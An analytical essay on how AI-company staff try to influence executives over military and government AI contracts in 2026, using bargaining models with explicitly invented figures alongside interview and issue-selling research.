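Senior people may have other things to lose, such as their projects, their friends and their say in the next decision. Some engineers in the survey by Widder and colleagues found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One interviewee said remote work had made objecting easier, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. An executive who has worked beside the chief executive for many years is in the opposite position. Applying this to any particular person is speculation, but it would help explain why sponsors so often express sympathy and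 then stop.

### Retaliation and honest disagreement

The risk of retaliation explains much of what happened in 2026. Google's executives had seen the government punish Anthropic. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and it gained more in May when it signed agreements with eight companies. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, said the Pentagon would "never again" rely on a single AI provider and called the new agreements a "counterstatement" to the Anthropic dispute.

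But requests for OpenAI to give its safety team more chips and for Google to give DeepMind a separate board also failed, though nobody had threatened to punish either company for agreeing. Retaliation gave companies another reason to refuse the kind of request they had often refused without it.

Leaders may also think the staff are wrong. Sergey Brin, Hassabis and Kent Walker all defended working with armed forces or governments, and there is no reason to assume they privately agreed with the protesters. Employees disagree among themselves too. Many at OpenAI wanted the government to have good AI and objected mainly to the haste.

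A disagreement about who decides would explain the missing clauses better than a disagreement about military work in general. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's red lines, and Google reportedly proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons during its negotiations, so on those two uses the leaders and their staff claimed to want much the same thing. But an executive can oppose mass surveillance and still believe that an elected government, not a supplier, should have the last word on what is lawful. An executive with that view will readily sign a statement of intent but decline a veto for the company, which is close to what Google did.

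### A bargaining example

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, analysed such disputes partly as bargaining between workers and management. Each side's power depends on how much it can cost the other to disagree, and on how well it can bear its own costs. For a threat to resign, this gives a simple rule. A company that cares only about money concedes if:

chance of a departure × cost of that departure > value of the contract + expected retaliation

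The figures that follow are invented. Suppose a contract is worth $200 million, and losing the chief scientist would cost the company $1 billion in delayed products. If the customer retaliates, the company would lose another $2 billion in sales.

| Chance of retaliation | Expected cost of refusing the contract | Chance of departure needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | Over 20 per cent |
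| 1 in 10 | $400 million | Over 40 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | $1.2 billion | Even a certain departure is not enough |

An executive who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the scientist will leave expects to lose $250 million by signing. The company should turn down the contract if there is no danger of retaliation for refusing, but should sign if the danger is one in ten, even though the scientist is equally determined in both cases. This is one way the same threat could have worked in 2018 and failed in 2026.

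The risk of losing the scientist counts against the contract only to the extent that signing it makes them more likely to leave. If they already have a 15 per cent chance of leaving to found a start-up, and signing raises that to 25 per cent, the contract adds an expected loss of $100 million, not $250 million. A famous researcher with many other plans may therefore have less leverage than their reputation suggests.

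The size of the request also matters. Suppose the customer would accept a new sentence about surveillance, and adding it would cost the company $5 million in lawyers' time and goodwill. A 1 per cent chance of losing the scientist would then justify the concession, because the expected loss is 1 per cent of $1 billion, or $10 million. Staff pressure should therefore change a contract's wording far more often than it stops a contract. OpenAI's amendment fits that prediction, and so does Maven, where Google only had to let a small contract run out.

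Public anger adds to the left side of the rule. Belfield expected companies that sell to the public, such as Google, to be more sensitive to it than companies with a few large clients, such as Palantir. OpenAI's customers did leave in 2026, but selling to the public does not help staff much if consumers aren't paying attention. Google's deal attracted much less attention than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who thought Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's, told Nolan that the lack of public debate was "disappointing".

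The rule leaves out conscience, and it fails for Anthropic. Amodei accepted a large expected loss though his staff had made no known threat. The rule would cover his decision if we assigned a value to the company's founding purpose, but then it would fit any decision.

### Why researchers lost their veto

Belfield also described military AI as a game in which employees, managers and the government could each block a change. At the time, few leading American AI organisations worked on autonomous weapons for the US government. All three players would have had to agree to change that, and many employees did not. He thought managers and officials had believed the game had only two players until employees surprised them.

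By 2026 the managers and officials could again proceed without the staff, partly because Google was selling access to a model that already existed. Maven had needed engineers to build and improve a particular system, and nine of them could delay a security feature by refusing to write it. The 2026 agreement gave the Pentagon access to Gemini. A researcher who then stopped work would slow down future models but would not end the Pentagon's access to the current one.

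Belfield anticipated something like this. He warned that researchers' bargaining power might shift if companies moved from research towards deploying finished technology, and that a larger supply of trained people could weaken it further. Nobody knew how scarce such people were, and the estimates he collected of their number ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000. He concluded that researchers' opportunity to influence companies might be shrinking but was unlikely to disappear, which still looks about right.

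He had better evidence that AI workers do leave. In a small British survey from 2019, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general. A departure causes an employer some difficulty, but it changes a contract only if the employer expects it and cannot easily replace the person.

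### Ten people or one

In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Hassabis himself advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Researchers who take this advice have to decide whether to organise a group or rely on one person.

In another invented example, suppose ten senior researchers agree to resign together if their company signs a contract. Losing one or two would be a nuisance, but losing eight or more would wreck a $1 billion project. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping their word, independently of the others, the chance that at least eight will resign is about 93 per cent, which is a very serious threat.

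The company now offers three of them $15 million each to stay, which lowers each one's chance of leaving to 30 per cent. The chance that at least eight of the ten will leave falls to about 40 per cent. The company has cut the threat to a $1 billion project by more than half, for at most $45 million.

As Turner predicted, the other seven may then lose confidence too, so their own 90 per cent starts to fall. A rumour of the offers could have the same effect, so the company may not have to pay.

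One irreplaceable person acting alone doesn't have to wonder whether partners will follow through. A bonus may also mean little to somebody who is already rich, so the company would have to offer something else, such as a new project or a promise to consult them next time. Turner chose Dean partly for these reasons. But if there is a 70 per cent chance that the one person does not want to fight, there is the same chance that the plan ends at the first serious conversation, whereas a group can continue after one member refuses.

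Engineers' accounts to Widder and colleagues give both strategies some support. One interviewee thought managers might give in if they stood to "lose a big chunk of employees", and that an individual's chances depended on their leverage. Another believed his departure had probably doomed a project, because he was the only person on it with serious software skills. A contractor heard that his client had cancelled the work after he quit. But one respondent who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the job and done it badly.

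### How staff get executives' attention

Before anyone can bargain, an executive has to notice the problem. Management researchers call the effort to get an executive's attention "issue selling". In the best-known study, published in 2001, Jane Dutton, Susan Ashford and colleagues asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe times they had tried to interest top management in an issue, and collected 82 accounts of successes and failures. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the managers used three kinds of tactics. They packaged the issue, for instance as a business plan or as part of an existing goal, and they involved colleagues and superiors. They also paid attention to process by preparing well, using formal channels and choosing the right moment.

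Turner did nearly all of this at Google and still failed, which suggests that lack of skill was not the reason. The hospital study is a limited guide to his situation because it relied on managers' memories of one organisation. Its issues also included outdated practices, budgets and patient safety, which top managers usually have some reason to want fixed, and nobody was asking the hospital to turn away its most powerful customer.

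Presenting an ethical concern as a practical one can work when the request is smaller, though newspapers seldom report such successes. Kate, the ethics worker who found everyone willing, told interviewers that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. A machine learning researcher in the study by Widder and colleagues was worried about software that identifies people from their faces. He told his managers that the team was understaffed, and so moved his project to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person.

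An argument based on business interest can fail when that interest changes. In early February 2026, a Google employee could argue that controversial government work endangered the company's reputation. A month later, after the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a colleague could reply that Google might lose revenue by refusing the work. An executive who had accepted only the business argument would then have had good reason to change sides.

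People who make business arguments may also have to prove them. An intern at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show the company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by slowing its product down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed responsible-AI staff, who most often said that catastrophic media attention, or the fear of it, had made their organisations act. Some asked hypothetical questions in meetings, such as what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out. The researchers then held a workshop at which 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to the board, to have a veto that other considerations could not override. They also thought outsiders could press a company more freely than employees, who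 might fear the consequences of speaking up. Both points fit the later disputes, in which Turner's review body had no veto over contracts and OpenAI changed its wording when outsiders and staff pushed at the same time.

Public campaigns are much easier to study than private ones. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) catalogued 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and examined several that succeeded. No comparable catalogue of private appeals exists, so nobody can calculate which method works more often. The interview studies only partly fill the gap. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

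Most employees with doubts probably never lobby anyone. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers, conducted in 2024 for researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet most said they would ignore the problem when work put them in a compromising position. An executive who hears from a hundred worried employees may therefore be hearing from a small share of those who are worried, and can reasonably expect most of them to keep working.

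### Saving influence for a larger issue

Insiders who stay quiet often have a respectable defence. They say their influence is limited and it would be foolish to use it up on a contract the company will sign anyway. A chief scientist who threatens to resign and fails to stop the contract has to leave or back down. Either way, he may be unable to help when the company later decides whether to release a truly dangerous model, and if he leaves, his replacement may care less about safety.

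Waiting can have a higher expected value than making a threat. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a threat has a 5 per cent chance of stopping a contract, and that an executive who waits and is still involved has a 20 per cent chance of changing a later decision that matters five times as much. If stopping the contract is worth 1, the threat is worth 0.05 (0.05 × 1) and waiting is worth 1 (0.20 × 5).

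But that assumes the executive will fight when the time comes. If the chance of that is only 1 in 25, waiting is worth 0.04, and the threat would have been better. The defence therefore depends on whether people who save their influence ever use it.

They may also be wrong to think their influence is fixed. Over six years, *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed employees at a high-tech manufacturer who wanted the company to consider the environment when it designed new manufacturing processes. The employees gradually accumulated assets and adjusted their methods based on earlier attempts, and their influence seems to have grown with practice. An executive who never objects doesn't get this practice and teaches the chief executive to expect no resistance.

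Designing a cleaner factory is very different from threatening to quit. An executive can make a reasoned objection many times but can resign only once. So the defence is fairly good for someone who won't threaten to resign, but poor for someone who won't forward a memo or ask the lawyers for one firm clause. Turner made a similar point about IASEAI, the association that promised a poll but never opened it. He said it could have avoided a public statement that would have harmed it and still introduced him to people privately.

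It is also hard to know what the larger issue would be. In September 2025, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and IASEAI's interim director, Mark Nitzberg, joined more than 300 people in calling for international bans on certain uses of AI, including mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Five months later, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about those two uses. Turner thought Google's contract might be the clearest red line its Gemini project would ever face. Someone who worries mainly about humans losing control of AI could honestly disagree and save their influence for that issue. But an insider can give this answer every time, since a more important decision could always be coming.

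Several kinds of evidence would support the defence. An executive could write down in advance which decision would make them resign, and leave the note with a board member or a lawyer. Dated records could show that someone who kept quiet about a contract later changed a more serious decision that the company was about to get wrong. Stronger evidence would be a comparison across many companies showing that executives who objected early lost more of the later arguments than those who waited.

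No such evidence is public for Dean or Hassabis, perhaps partly because of confidentiality. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety concerns can stop a release, but nobody has linked it to influence that an executive had saved by staying silent elsewhere. Internal records do sometimes become public, as OpenAI's memo on Microsoft's approval rights did about seven years after it was written, because Elon Musk sued.
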